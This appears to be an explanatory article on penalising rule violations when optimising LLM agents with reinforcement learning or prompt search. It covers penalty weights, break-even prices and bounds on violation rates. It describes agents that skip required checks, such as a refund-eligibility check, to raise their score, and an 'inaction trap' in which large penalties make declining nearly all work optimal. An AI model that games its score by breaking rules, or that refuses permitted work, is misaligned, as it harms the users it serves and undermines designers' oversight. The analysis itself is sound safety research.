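# Penalising rule violations when optimising LLM agents: weighted scores, penalty size and gaming

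## What the penalised score is and how agents are optimised on it

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task by calling software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. Developers can optimise an agent with a program that runs it many times, scores each run and changes the agent to raise the score. When some actions are forbidden, the simplest score is a reward for doing the task minus a fixed penalty if the agent broke a rule.

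The penalty is meant to discourage rule violations that the result alone may not reveal. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated customer-support desk that has seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must identify the customer, find the order, consult the refund policy for that item and check that the order is eligible before it pays back the authorised sum and writes its reply. The refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has confirmed anything, as a real payment interface would, so an agent can skip the eligibility check and finish one step sooner. If the item is refundable at full price, the customer still gets the right amount and the same reply as after a correct run. Optimising on the result alone therefore does nothing to preserve the check, and any bonus for speed favours dropping it.

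One complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final state, is an episode. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets this out formally as an alternating sequence of observations and agent outputs, with a single reward when the interaction ends and none before. The penalised score builds that single reward from three quantities. The task reward R measures how well the agent did the task, on a scale from 0 to 1; for many tasks it takes only the two end values. The violation flag V is 1 if the agent broke a critical rule anywhere in the episode and 0 if it did not, a critical rule being one that the designer wants the agent never to break, whatever the gain for the task. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is the number of points that a violation costs. The score is then

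S = R − λV

Optimisers work with averages over many episodes, and the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is just the share of 1s. So the expected score is

E[S] = E[R] − λ · P(V = 1)

where P(V = 1) is the violation rate, the share of episodes in which the agent breaks a critical rule. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and breaks a rule in 30 of them, with λ = 0.5. Its average score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. An agent that succeeds in 65 episodes and never breaks a rule has exactly the same average. Researchers call this folding of several objectives into one number scalarisation.

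The software that sets the flag needs the record of what the agent did. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs of the refund desk, including the skipped eligibility check, and asked a 14-billion-parameter language model to judge the results. When the model read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged the runs with an unchanged reply exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, so it detected none of these faults. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. A simple rule checker also caught every skipped check. These were planted faults on one simulated desk, so the perfect results may not hold for messier violations, but the reply-only judge's failure will, because no judge can find a fault that leaves no trace in what it reads.

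### The four kinds of episode

If the task reward is either 0 or 1, every episode falls into one of four kinds.

| Kind of episode | R | V | Score S | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Violating success | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violating failure | 0 | 1 | −λ | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

A refund agent that skips the required check can produce either a violating success or a violating failure. If a full refund is due, the agent still pays the right amount, so the episode is a violating success. If a restocking fee applies, refunding the whole order total, as Mohammadi's faulty run does, pays too much, so the episode is a violating failure.

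For any positive λ, a clean success scores highest and a violating failure lowest. The order of the other two outcomes depends on λ. If λ is below 1, an agent that completes the task by breaking the rule outscores one that keeps the rule and fails. At λ = 1 both score zero, and above 1 the agent that keeps the rule scores higher. The threshold is 1 because the maximum task reward is 1; on a scale of 0 to 10 it would be 10. With partial rewards, a small penalty can leave a violating episode ahead of a clean one (at λ = 0.5, a violating episode with R = 0.9 scores 0.4 and beats a clean one with R = 0.3), whereas any λ above 1 ranks every clean episode above every violating one. These rankings apply to single episodes. Whether keeping or breaking the rule scores better on average also depends on how often each leads to success, so a penalty well below 1 can be enough to remove the advantage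 of breaking the rule.

Agents often reach the right outcome while breaking a rule. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven language models through 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and graded outcome and process separately as pass or fail. Of the 840 episodes, 69.3% reached the right outcome, but only 13.8% did so while following the required process, and 55.5% did so while breaking at least one requirement. The process grade is strict because any failed finding counts, however minor, and it depends partly on a language model's judgement. Counting only the rules a designer considers critical would give a lower figure. Still, the process check rejected four in five of the episodes that an outcome-only score would reward in full.

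### Flags, counts and constraints

A violation flag deducts λ once per episode, however many times the agent breaks a rule, so violations after the first add no further penalty. If the score instead counts violations, an episode with N violations scores S = R − λN, and the average deduction is λ · E[N].

*RetroAgent* (2026) uses a small counted penalty of this sort to train an agent that plans how to make a molecule from available building blocks. A completed route earns 1 point, minus deductions for a long search or a deep route, and minus 0.05 for every turn with a tool error or no valid tool call. Ten faulty turns therefore remove half a point. An episode that finds no complete route scores a flat −1 (or −1.5 if the agent never made a valid call), regardless of the number of faulty turns. This penalty is for clumsy tool use. A critical rule would need a larger one, but the score would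 be calculated the same way.

Flags and counts also give different statistics. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalise each offending action separately and report an average of 0.66 violations per episode after training for an agent that works by shell commands. That average could mean that 66% of episodes contain one violation each, or that far fewer episodes contain several each. For a rule that the agent must not break even once, the violation rate (the share of episodes with at least one violation) is the more direct measure, though the count is more informative about how bad the violating episodes are.

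In mathematical optimisation, every acceptable solution must satisfy a hard constraint, while a soft constraint can be broken, but breaking it worsens the objective. The designer means a critical rule as a hard constraint, and subtracting λ for a violation turns it into a soft one. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) instead formulate the problem as maximising the average task reward subject to a separate limit on each average cost, and they call a prompt feasible only if it meets every limit. If the cost were the violation flag and its limit were zero, only prompts that never break the rule would be feasible. They also warn that optimising a prompt does not replace hard safeguards when actions are irreversible or the stakes are high.

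In its default mode, CXBench prevents the agent from submitting a business action that the customer hasn't confirmed. The agent can draft the action but has no tool for submitting it, and the surrounding software submits the draft only once the customer has confirmed the required fields. This works however the agent was trained, so no penalty is needed. Other requirements concern what the agent says, such as telling a customer about the right procedure for a written complaint, and CXBench can only grade those afterwards.

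The penalised score comes from penalty methods, which solve constrained problems with tools made for unconstrained ones. A penalty method drops the constraint and adds to the objective a penalty coefficient multiplied by a measure of violation, which is zero wherever the constraint holds. It solves that easier problem, raises the coefficient (by a factor of ten, say), solves again from the previous answer, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the successive solutions approach the solution of the original problem. This guarantee depends on raising the coefficient, so it does not carry over when a designer gives an agent a single fixed λ. Starting with a huge coefficient to compensate causes trouble even in the classical setting, because it makes the problem numerically awkward and slows convergence. The classical measure of violation also usually grows with distance from the permitted region,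 so a numerical method can use it to move closer, and replacing it with a flag that is either 0 or 1 removes that information.

### Reinforcement learning on the score

Agents are widely optimised with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters, or with prompt search, which rewrites the instructions or program code around the model without changing the model itself. Dong and colleagues ran both on scores with fixed weights, as comparisons for their own method, which adjusts the score's weights during the search.

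In reinforcement learning the thing to improve is the policy, the agent's way of choosing actions, described by the probabilities it gives them. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, show that the whole line of policy-gradient methods for language models maximises one quantity, the expected reward of an episode. Put the penalised score in the place of the reward and the direction in which to change the weights θ is

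∇J(θ) = E[ S · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ after the history hₜ. The sum points in the direction that would make this episode's actions more likely, and the score S scales the step and sets its sign. The behaviour of the tools does not appear in the formula, because the policy's weights do not affect how a payment system responds. The optimiser therefore needs no model of the refund desk. It needs no representation of the rule either, because the designer's judgement of the actions enters only through S.

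Used raw, that factor makes for noisy learning, since a score of 0.5 is good on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Earlier methods trained a second network, a critic, to estimate what score to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the agent's other attempts at the same task as the yardstick, which saves the memory a critic would take. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for training agents. In outline it works like this:

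1. The current policy attempts one task several times, each attempt a complete episode.
2. The scoring code computes S for every attempt.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage, its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean) / std.
4. The update makes the tokens that the agent wrote in attempt i more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a further term holds the policy near a reference model.

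In a group of four attempts, one of each kind in the table, λ = 0.5 gives scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.25. The violating success scores 0.25 above the mean, so the update reinforces it despite the penalty. The clean failure scores 0.25 below the mean, so the update discourages it. With λ = 2 the mean is −0.5, and the update instead discourages the violating success and reinforces the clean failure. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales these gaps differently in each group, so the effect of the same penalty varies between groups. When all attempts in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

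In this basic form, every token of an attempt shares the same advantage. If the refund agent verified the customer, looked up the order and then skipped the eligibility check, a negative advantage discourages the good steps along with the bad one. The effect of the check becomes distinguishable from that of the other steps only over many groups, through the difference between attempts with and without it. Li and Shi partly avoid this problem by applying the penalty to the tokens of the offending action, which requires a rule checker that can identify that action.

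### Prompt search on the score

Prompt search suits developers who cannot change a model's weights, or cannot run the thousands of episodes that reinforcement learning often takes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pool containing one prompt. In each round, it picks a prompt from the pool, runs the agent on a small batch of tasks, and collects the scores and written feedback, such as error messages or failed checklist items. A language model uses the record of the runs and the feedback to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The agent then runs the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the search adds the new prompt to the pool and tests it on a validation set; otherwise it discards it. When the budget runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. Across six tasks, this method beat GRPO by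 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer episodes.

The same loop can rewrite an agent's prompt or its entire harness, the program that manages the model's tools, memory and stopping rule. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent revise the harness. Fifteen attempts per benchmark raised the average test score over six benchmarks from 58.6% to 69.5% without changing the model. *HarnessFlow* uses records of past runs to guide the next revision and scores to choose which candidates to revise again, and it keeps the candidate with the highest validation score.

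In prompt search, unlike in GRPO, the feedback can describe a violation in words. It may state that the agent skipped the eligibility check, and the rewriting model may respond with a sharper instruction. But the search decides whether to keep the new prompt by comparing average scores, even when the rule is critical. Suppose the old prompt gives 80% success and a 5% violation rate, and a rewrite gives 90% success and a 20% violation rate. At λ = 0.5 the old prompt averages 0.775 and the new one 0.80, so the search keeps the new prompt, with four times the violations, even if the feedback described every one of them. Similarly, a rule written into the agent's own instructions influences how the agent behaves, and so which candidates and attempts are compared, but the comparison accounts for the rule only through λV.

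Earlier methods typically choose the prompt with the best validation score, but some recent optimisers don't have to. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), a language-model agent runs the whole search. It rechecks promising prompts on further examples and probes cases that failed before, and the prompt it chooses sometimes does better on the test set than the top scorer would have. An optimiser of this kind could reject a high-scoring prompt because its records show many skipped checks. Whether it does so depends on the model's judgement, which the designer can't control by setting λ.

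## Why a fixed penalty works as a price

When an optimiser ranks policies by average score, a violation is an expense of λ points, and extra task success can pay for it. Take a safer policy with average task reward R₁ and violation rate v₁, and a riskier policy whose values R₂ and v₂ are both higher. The riskier policy has the better average score when R₂ − λv₂ exceeds R₁ − λv₁, which rearranges to

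R₂ − R₁ > λ(v₂ − v₁)

The riskier policy scores higher when its gain in expected task reward exceeds the penalty λ times its rise in violation probability. Dividing the gain by the rise gives the break-even penalty, which is the task reward gained per additional violation. The optimiser chooses the riskier policy if λ is below this value and the safer one if λ is above it. The importance the designer places on the rule affects this choice only through the size of λ.

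### Three policies for a refund agent

Suppose a prompt search on the refund desk has produced three policies (the numbers are invented). The careful policy checks eligibility before almost every payment, succeeds in 70% of episodes and breaks a critical rule in 2%. The shortcut policy pays whenever a request looks plausible, succeeds in 90% of episodes and breaks a rule in 30%. The third policy declines almost everything, so it never breaks a rule but succeeds in only the 5% of episodes where refusal was the right outcome.

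| Policy | Success rate | Violation rate | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | −2.10 | −11.10 |
| Declines almost everything | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The shortcut gains 0.20 more task reward than the careful policy but has a violation rate 0.28 higher, so the break-even penalty λ is 0.20/0.28, or about 0.71. Below that, the shortcut scores higher. The careful policy gains 0.65 more reward than the declining one and violates in 2% of episodes, so it scores higher than declining until λ reaches 0.65/0.02 = 32.5. Above 32.5, the best available policy is to do almost nothing. Li and Shi call this outcome an inaction trap, and it also occurs in experiments.

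Any λ between 0.71 and 32.5 selects the same careful policy, so raising λ from 1 to 30 leaves violations at 2%. Within this range, violations fall only if the search finds another policy. Suppose it finds one that checks every order twice, succeeds in 69% of episodes and violates in 1%. Compared with the careful policy, its task reward and violation rate are both 0.01 lower, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 1. It also scores higher than declining everything until λ reaches 64.

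The break-even λ can also be much higher than 0.71. A different shortcut might give the same 90% success but break the rule in only 5% of episodes, perhaps because the agent works faster throughout and only occasionally forgets the check. The gain is still 0.20, but the violation rate rises by only 0.03, so this policy beats the careful one at any λ below about 6.7. A shortcut that achieves the same gain with fewer violations takes a larger penalty to deter, because each violation brings in more task reward.

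### Certain violations and small risks

A λ above 1 ranks every clean episode above every violating one. This is enough when the violation is certain, because an agent that can finish a task only by breaking the rule scores higher by giving up. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven objectives for agents with a limited budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. One of them stops just short of this ranking by capping the penalty for overspending at 1, so a success that exceeds the budget never scores below a failure that respects it.

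The argument also depends on the task reward having an upper limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises against treating violations as a deduction from reward because, without such a limit, the agent may find a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

Most violations by an LLM agent are a matter of risk, though. The agent pays after a hasty reading of the refund policy, and some of those payments turn out to break a rule. If haste raises the chance of success by g and the chance of a violation by ε, it pays whenever ε is smaller than g/λ. With g = 0.2 and λ = 10, the agent gains from any added risk below 2%. With λ = 1,000 the limit falls to 0.02%, which on a desk handling 100,000 requests a month still leaves room for up to 20 extra violations a month. Raising λ shrinks the risk worth taking, but for every fixed λ some risk is small enough to pay.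 (Guarantees for large penalties exist, but they need some condition that keeps the risk from being arbitrarily small.)

A designer who wants the agent never to break the rule, whatever the gain, would reject both the certain violation and the 0.02% risk, but a fixed λ above 1 rules out only the certain violation.

### The same price on wrong answers

Researchers have worked this logic out most fully for a simpler task, answering factual questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models go on making up facts partly because most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. A model that guesses can only gain. They propose instead to write a confidence threshold t into each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the model's probability of being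 right, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the stated confidence. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 text prints 2 for the middle one, but the formula gives 3.)

The refund agent's condition has the same form. A correct answer is a clean success, "I don't know" is a clean failure, and a wrong answer is a violating failure that scores −λ. If the model's answer would be correct with probability p, answering adds p to the expected task reward and 1 − p to the violation probability. Answering therefore raises the expected score when p > λ(1 − p), or equivalently when p > λ/(1 + λ), so choosing a penalty also sets a confidence threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a training reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining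 and −1 for an error sets the threshold at 0.5. No finite penalty raises the threshold to 1. At λ = 99, answering still raises the expected score when the chance of error is just under 1%.

The three ranges of λ in the refund example also appear with real models. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. On accuracy alone o4-mini is ahead, but its extra 2 points of accuracy come with 49 more points of error, so a penalty above about 0.04 per error (0.02/0.49) reverses the ranking. A penalty above about 0.85 (0.22/0.26) puts both models below one that declines every question. At the common penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini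 scores −0.04 and o4-mini −0.51.

### Violations after the first

The examples so far have at most one violation per episode. Agents on long tasks have many chances to break a rule, but the flag lowers the score only for the first breach. Once the refund agent has issued a refund without checking eligibility, it can send a customer's details to an address it never confirmed without a further penalty, and only task reward can still change its score.

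With the flag, several violations can raise the score when a single one would lower it. Suppose the agent can skip three required checks, each skip adds 0.15 to its chance of success, and λ is 0.4. Skipping one check adds 0.15 and skipping two adds 0.3, both less than the penalty of 0.4. Skipping all three adds 0.45, and the penalty is still 0.4. The best-scoring policy skips either no checks or all three, and here it skips all three. If the score instead deducts 0.4 for each violation, three skips lose 1.2, and the agent does best by skipping none.

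Risks overlap in a similar way. If a policy already has a probability v of breaking some rule, a new habit with an independent risk q raises the probability of at least one violation by q(1 − v), because the penalty is already due in a share v of episodes. This overlap reduces the expected penalty from a new risk by 30% for the shortcut policy (v = 0.30), but by very little for a policy that rarely breaks rules.

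Multiplying by zero instead of deducting a penalty doesn't help. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* notes that two violations then cannot count as worse than one, because zero times zero is still zero. Under Li and Shi's penalty per action, however, an agent that has already called a tool too often incurs another penalty for the next unnecessary call.

### Minor and grave breaches

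Counting violations still gives each one the same penalty, however serious it is. Economists have long studied this problem in legal punishment. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) observes that if the law executes people both for a minor assault and for murder, an assailant has no further punishment to fear for killing. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Stigler calls the missing incentive marginal deterrence. To provide it, the expected penalty has to rise with the gravity of the offence by enough that the larger offence brings no extra net gain.

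On the refund desk, one critical rule might require the agent to look up a restocking fee, and another might forbid it to pay anyone whose identity it hasn't confirmed. With λ = 2 for both, an agent that is going to break one of them scores highest by breaking whichever adds more to its task reward. If paying an unverified caller succeeds slightly more often than skipping the fee lookup, the more serious violation scores higher. Separate penalties correct this if the difference between them exceeds the extra task reward from paying the caller. Penalties of 1.5 for skipping the lookup and 5 for paying the caller would do so for any task reward between 0 and 1, at least when the agent is choosing between two certain violations.

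*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) models an authority that monitors every level of a harmful activity at the same rate. In the model, the expected penalty for the less harmful acts should rise by less than the harm does, and some very minor acts should be legal. Grading penalties this way gives people a reason not to commit larger offences, but more people then commit small ones. The designer of an agent may not be able to avoid this by raising the top penalty, because in the refund example a penalty above 32.5 makes declining everything the best policy. If that sets a ceiling for grave breaches, the designer can widen the gap between the penalties further only by lowering the penalty for minor breaches, and more of those will then raise the agent's score.

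Lamb and colleagues' comparison is relevant to this trade-off because an agent can exceed a budget by a little or a lot. They trained language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on tasks that an agent solves by writing code, and told each model its remaining budget at every turn. A fixed score of −1 for any overspend, regardless of the task result, generally gave the best compliance with the budget. A penalty that starts at the limit and grows with the overspend most often gave the highest rate of success within a particular budget. Combining a step penalty at the limit with one that grows with the overspend came closest to the best method on average across budgets. These results fit the pricing argument fairly well, since a step heavily penalises even a small first breach, while a graded penalty gives an agent that has already overspent a reason to stop. For critical rules, where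 the first breach matters most, the results support keeping a substantial step and adding a penalty that grows with the severity of the breach.

### Fines and the chance of detection

In the economic theory of fines, an offender's expected gain has almost the same form as the penalised score. Stigler cites a formula by the economist Gary Becker in which an offender gains Y, pays a fine f if caught, and is caught with probability p. The expected gain is Y − pf, and someone indifferent to risk decides on that amount alone. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction therefore deters such a person about as much as a certain fine of $100.

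An agent's effective penalty shrinks in the same way when the checker misses violations or wrongly flags clean episodes. Wrongful flags weaken the penalty, as Stigler notes of convicting innocent people, because an agent that keeps the rule can still be penalised. If the checker flags a share d of violating episodes and a share f of clean ones, it flags a policy with violation rate v at the rate f + (d − f)v, and the effective penalty for a violation is λ(d − f). Suppose the designer of the refund agent sets λ = 1, above the 0.71 needed, but the checker catches only 70% of violating episodes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The effective penalty is then 0.6, which is too low, and the shortcut wins with an average score of 0.62 against 0.588 for the careful policy.

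Stigler argues that enforcement should aim for as much compliance as society thinks it can afford, since catching every offender would cost too much. On this view, some offences are acceptable. A fixed penalty λ in an agent's score rests on the same assumption, so it suits a rule against wasteful tool calls better than a rule against paying strangers.

### The day-care fine, and where the analogy fails

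In the best-known experiment on fines, the fine increased the behaviour it was meant to reduce. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four were the control group. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

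The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups per centre a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The control centres averaged 10, 9 and 8 over the same periods.

The price condition explains why a small fine fails to stop parents who value the extra time at more than 10 shekels, but not why lateness doubled. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations for the doubling and cannot choose between them. The contract had never specified what would happen to late parents, so the fine may have reassured them that nothing worse was coming. Or parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Both can explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, though the second needs the further assumption that a service, once sold, remains a commodity. Gneezy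 and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

The field result may depend on the setting. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues put the same situation to online survey participants. Fines reduced the lateness that participants expected and did not shift their moral attitudes. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, so the study doesn't overturn the field result.

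Either way, the reversal has no counterpart in an exact optimiser of S. An optimiser has no guilt and no fear of unspecified sanctions for a fine to displace. If λ is 0, the score contains no reason to avoid violations, and a higher λ can only add one. The proof takes two lines. Let policy 1 score best at λ₁ and policy 2 score best at a higher penalty λ₂. Then

R₁ − λ₁v₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁v₂ and R₂ − λ₂v₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂v₁

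Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(v₁ − v₂) ≥ 0, so v₂ cannot be larger than v₁. If the optimiser finds the best-scoring policy each time and the flag is accurate, raising the penalty cannot increase the violation rate, though it may leave it unchanged.

Telling the language model inside an agent about the penalty is no substitute for including the penalty in the score that the optimiser maximises. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, stated the scoring rule to four leading models of 2025, the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose. Yet at thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Smaller models hardly reacted to the threshold when Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,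 tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, which is the wrong direction, as at the day-care centres. The models' ignorance of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because they barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct.

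Training with a fixed penalty doesn't guarantee the behaviour that scores best under it, because reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps and may never reach the best one. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that gives +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer. Where questions share the parameters that control this tendency, the model becomes less likely to answer even those it would probably get right. As answers become rare, the training signal that could restore them fades, and so does the term that normally keeps the policy near the original model. Meanwhile, the average score rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement. The proof covers a simplified class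 of policies, but the collapse also occurred in tests on language models.

Changing the size of the penalty may have little effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained a model with different rewards for abstaining and found that the share of questions it answered barely changed. They regained control by training the model only to answer correctly and using a separate confidence estimate to decide when it should abstain. The developer can adjust the confidence threshold after training.

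## How large the penalty must be

For any fixed λ, some risks are small enough to be worth taking. But if every policy that can break a critical rule does so fairly often, a designer can still guarantee complete safety with a finite penalty large enough to make all such policies score worse than a safe one. If some policies break critical rules only very rarely, the designer can guarantee a limit on the violation rate, but not zero violations.

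### The basic proof

Call a policy safe if its violation rate is exactly zero. Let R_max be a limit that no policy's average task reward can exceed, and let R_safe be the best average task reward obtainable with no violations. Suppose also that every unsafe policy breaks a critical rule with probability at least η (eta), a fixed number above zero. Then any penalty

λ > (R_max − R_safe)/η

makes every optimal policy safe.

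The best safe policy incurs no penalty, so it scores R_safe. An unsafe policy earns at most R_max and loses at least λη, so it scores at most R_max − λη. The condition on λ rearranges to R_max − λη < R_safe. Every unsafe policy therefore scores less than the best safe one, and none can be optimal.

Safe policies incur no penalty, so the safe policy with the highest score also has the highest task reward. Optimisation therefore produces the same policy as it would if the rule were a hard constraint. With R_max = 1, R_safe = 0.7 and η = 0.05, any penalty above 6 is enough. If the least risky unsafe policy violates the rule in only 0.1% of episodes, the threshold rises to 300.

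This threshold is sufficient but may be higher than necessary, because it covers the case of an unsafe policy that earns the maximum reward while violating as rarely as possible. The exact threshold is the largest value of (R − R_safe)/v among the unsafe policies, where R is a policy's average task reward and v is its violation rate. For the three refund policies, the first threshold is 47.5 and the exact threshold is 32.5.

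### What the proof assumes

The task reward must have an upper limit, which it has here because R lies between 0 and 1.

A penalty can bring the violation rate to zero only if some available policy never breaks the rules. If the refund desk's own records are wrong for 1% of orders, even the most careful agent will sometimes pay out against the rules. A very large λ then favours the policy with the lowest achievable violation rate.

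The proof assumes that the optimiser finds a policy with the best score. If it stops at a policy whose score is within δ of the best, the proof still works with a slightly larger penalty, λ > (R_max − R_safe + δ)/η, but designers rarely know δ. Optimisers also estimate scores from samples. A policy that breaks a rule in 1 of 10,000 episodes shows no violation in about 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes, and in those batches λ has no effect on its score.

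The flag must be accurate. If the checker makes mistakes, the reduced effective penalty has to exceed the threshold.

The remaining assumption, the margin η, is the hardest to satisfy with a language model.

### Why language models break the margin

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a number z for each token in its vocabulary, then converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each token's exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Because exp(z) is always positive, every token has a nonzero probability, and so does every finite sequence of tokens, including a call that issues a forbidden refund. If the call is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of one in a thousand, the model writes it with probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Training can lower this probability further, but never to zero.

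As a result, unsafe policies' violation rates have no positive lower bound η. Strictly speaking, no policy is safe if the agent can make the forbidden call and samples from the full distribution.

The guarantee can hold even without the margin. Suppose an agent can vary its haste x from 0 to 1, and its average task reward is 0.7 + 0.3x. In one version, the agent follows either a careful routine or a shortcut, and x is the probability that it takes the shortcut. The shortcut breaks a rule in 30% of episodes, so the violation rate is 0.3x. The score is 0.7 + 0.3x − 0.3λx, and any λ above 1 makes x = 0 the best choice. This is true even though the violation rate can be arbitrarily small, because the extra reward and the violation rate both shrink in proportion to x.

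In another version, the violation rate is 0.3x², so slight haste is almost harmless. The best choice is now x = 1/(2λ), which is above zero for every λ, so no finite penalty eliminates violations entirely. At λ = 10 the agent violates in 0.075% of episodes, and at λ = 100 in 0.00075%.

Optimisation theory makes the same distinction. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that for convex problems a finite penalty coefficient gives exactly the solutions of the constrained problem, provided it exceeds the problem's dual variable. The dual variable measures how fast the best achievable reward would rise if the limit were relaxed slightly. The theorem also requires some solution that stays strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is a violation rate of zero. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) notes that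 the coefficient needed may grow to infinity when conditions of this kind fail. In the version with squared risk, the best achievable reward does rise at an unlimited rate when the limit is first relaxed.

The shape of the penalty also affects how large its coefficient must be. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly, and only certain non-smooth penalties can do so with a finite one. Subtracting λ times the violation rate is better in this respect than squaring the rate, because a squared penalty would barely lower the score for the first small violations.

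A designer can also restore a margin by restricting what the agent does. Suppose the agent always picks its most probable token, the tools always respond in the same way, and the designer scores the agent on a fixed set of 500 tasks. Each task then either produces a violation or doesn't, so the violation rate is a multiple of 1/500. With R_safe = 0.7, any λ above 150 guarantees that the best policy breaks no rule on those 500 tasks, but not on new ones. Removing the forbidden call from the agent's tools, as CXBench does, also prevents that violation on new tasks.

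### A limit on the violation rate

Even without a margin, the optimal policy must score at least as well as the best safe policy. If the optimal policy has task reward R* and violation rate v*, then R* − λv* ≥ R_safe, and since R* is at most R_max,

v* ≤ (R_max − R_safe)/λ

For λ = 10, R_max = 1 and R_safe = 0.7, the optimal policy breaks a rule in at most 3% of episodes. The inequality also gives R* ≥ R_safe, so the optimal policy does at least as well at the task as the best safe policy.

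This argument is standard for penalty methods. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies it to a set of value estimates that should satisfy certain inequalities. There too, the violation is at most a constant divided by the penalty weight, so it shrinks to zero as the weight grows.

A language model may have no perfectly safe policy to compare with, but a nearly safe one is enough. If some known policy earns R₀ and violates at rate v₀, the same steps give v* ≤ v₀ + (R_max − R₀)/λ. For example, if the comparison policy has 70% success and a violation rate of 0.1%, the optimal policy at λ = 10 has a violation rate of at most 3.1%.

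Rearranging the bound gives the penalty that guarantees a chosen violation rate. The table shows this penalty for three values of R_safe, with R_max = 1.

| Highest acceptable violation rate | R_safe = 0.05 | R_safe = 0.70 | R_safe = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.001% | 95,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |

The actual violation rate may be far lower than the bound. In the haste example with squared risk, it was 0.075% at λ = 10, where the bound is 3%. But the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the policies, because there might be one that always succeeds and commits violations in just under 3% of episodes, and it would win at λ = 10.

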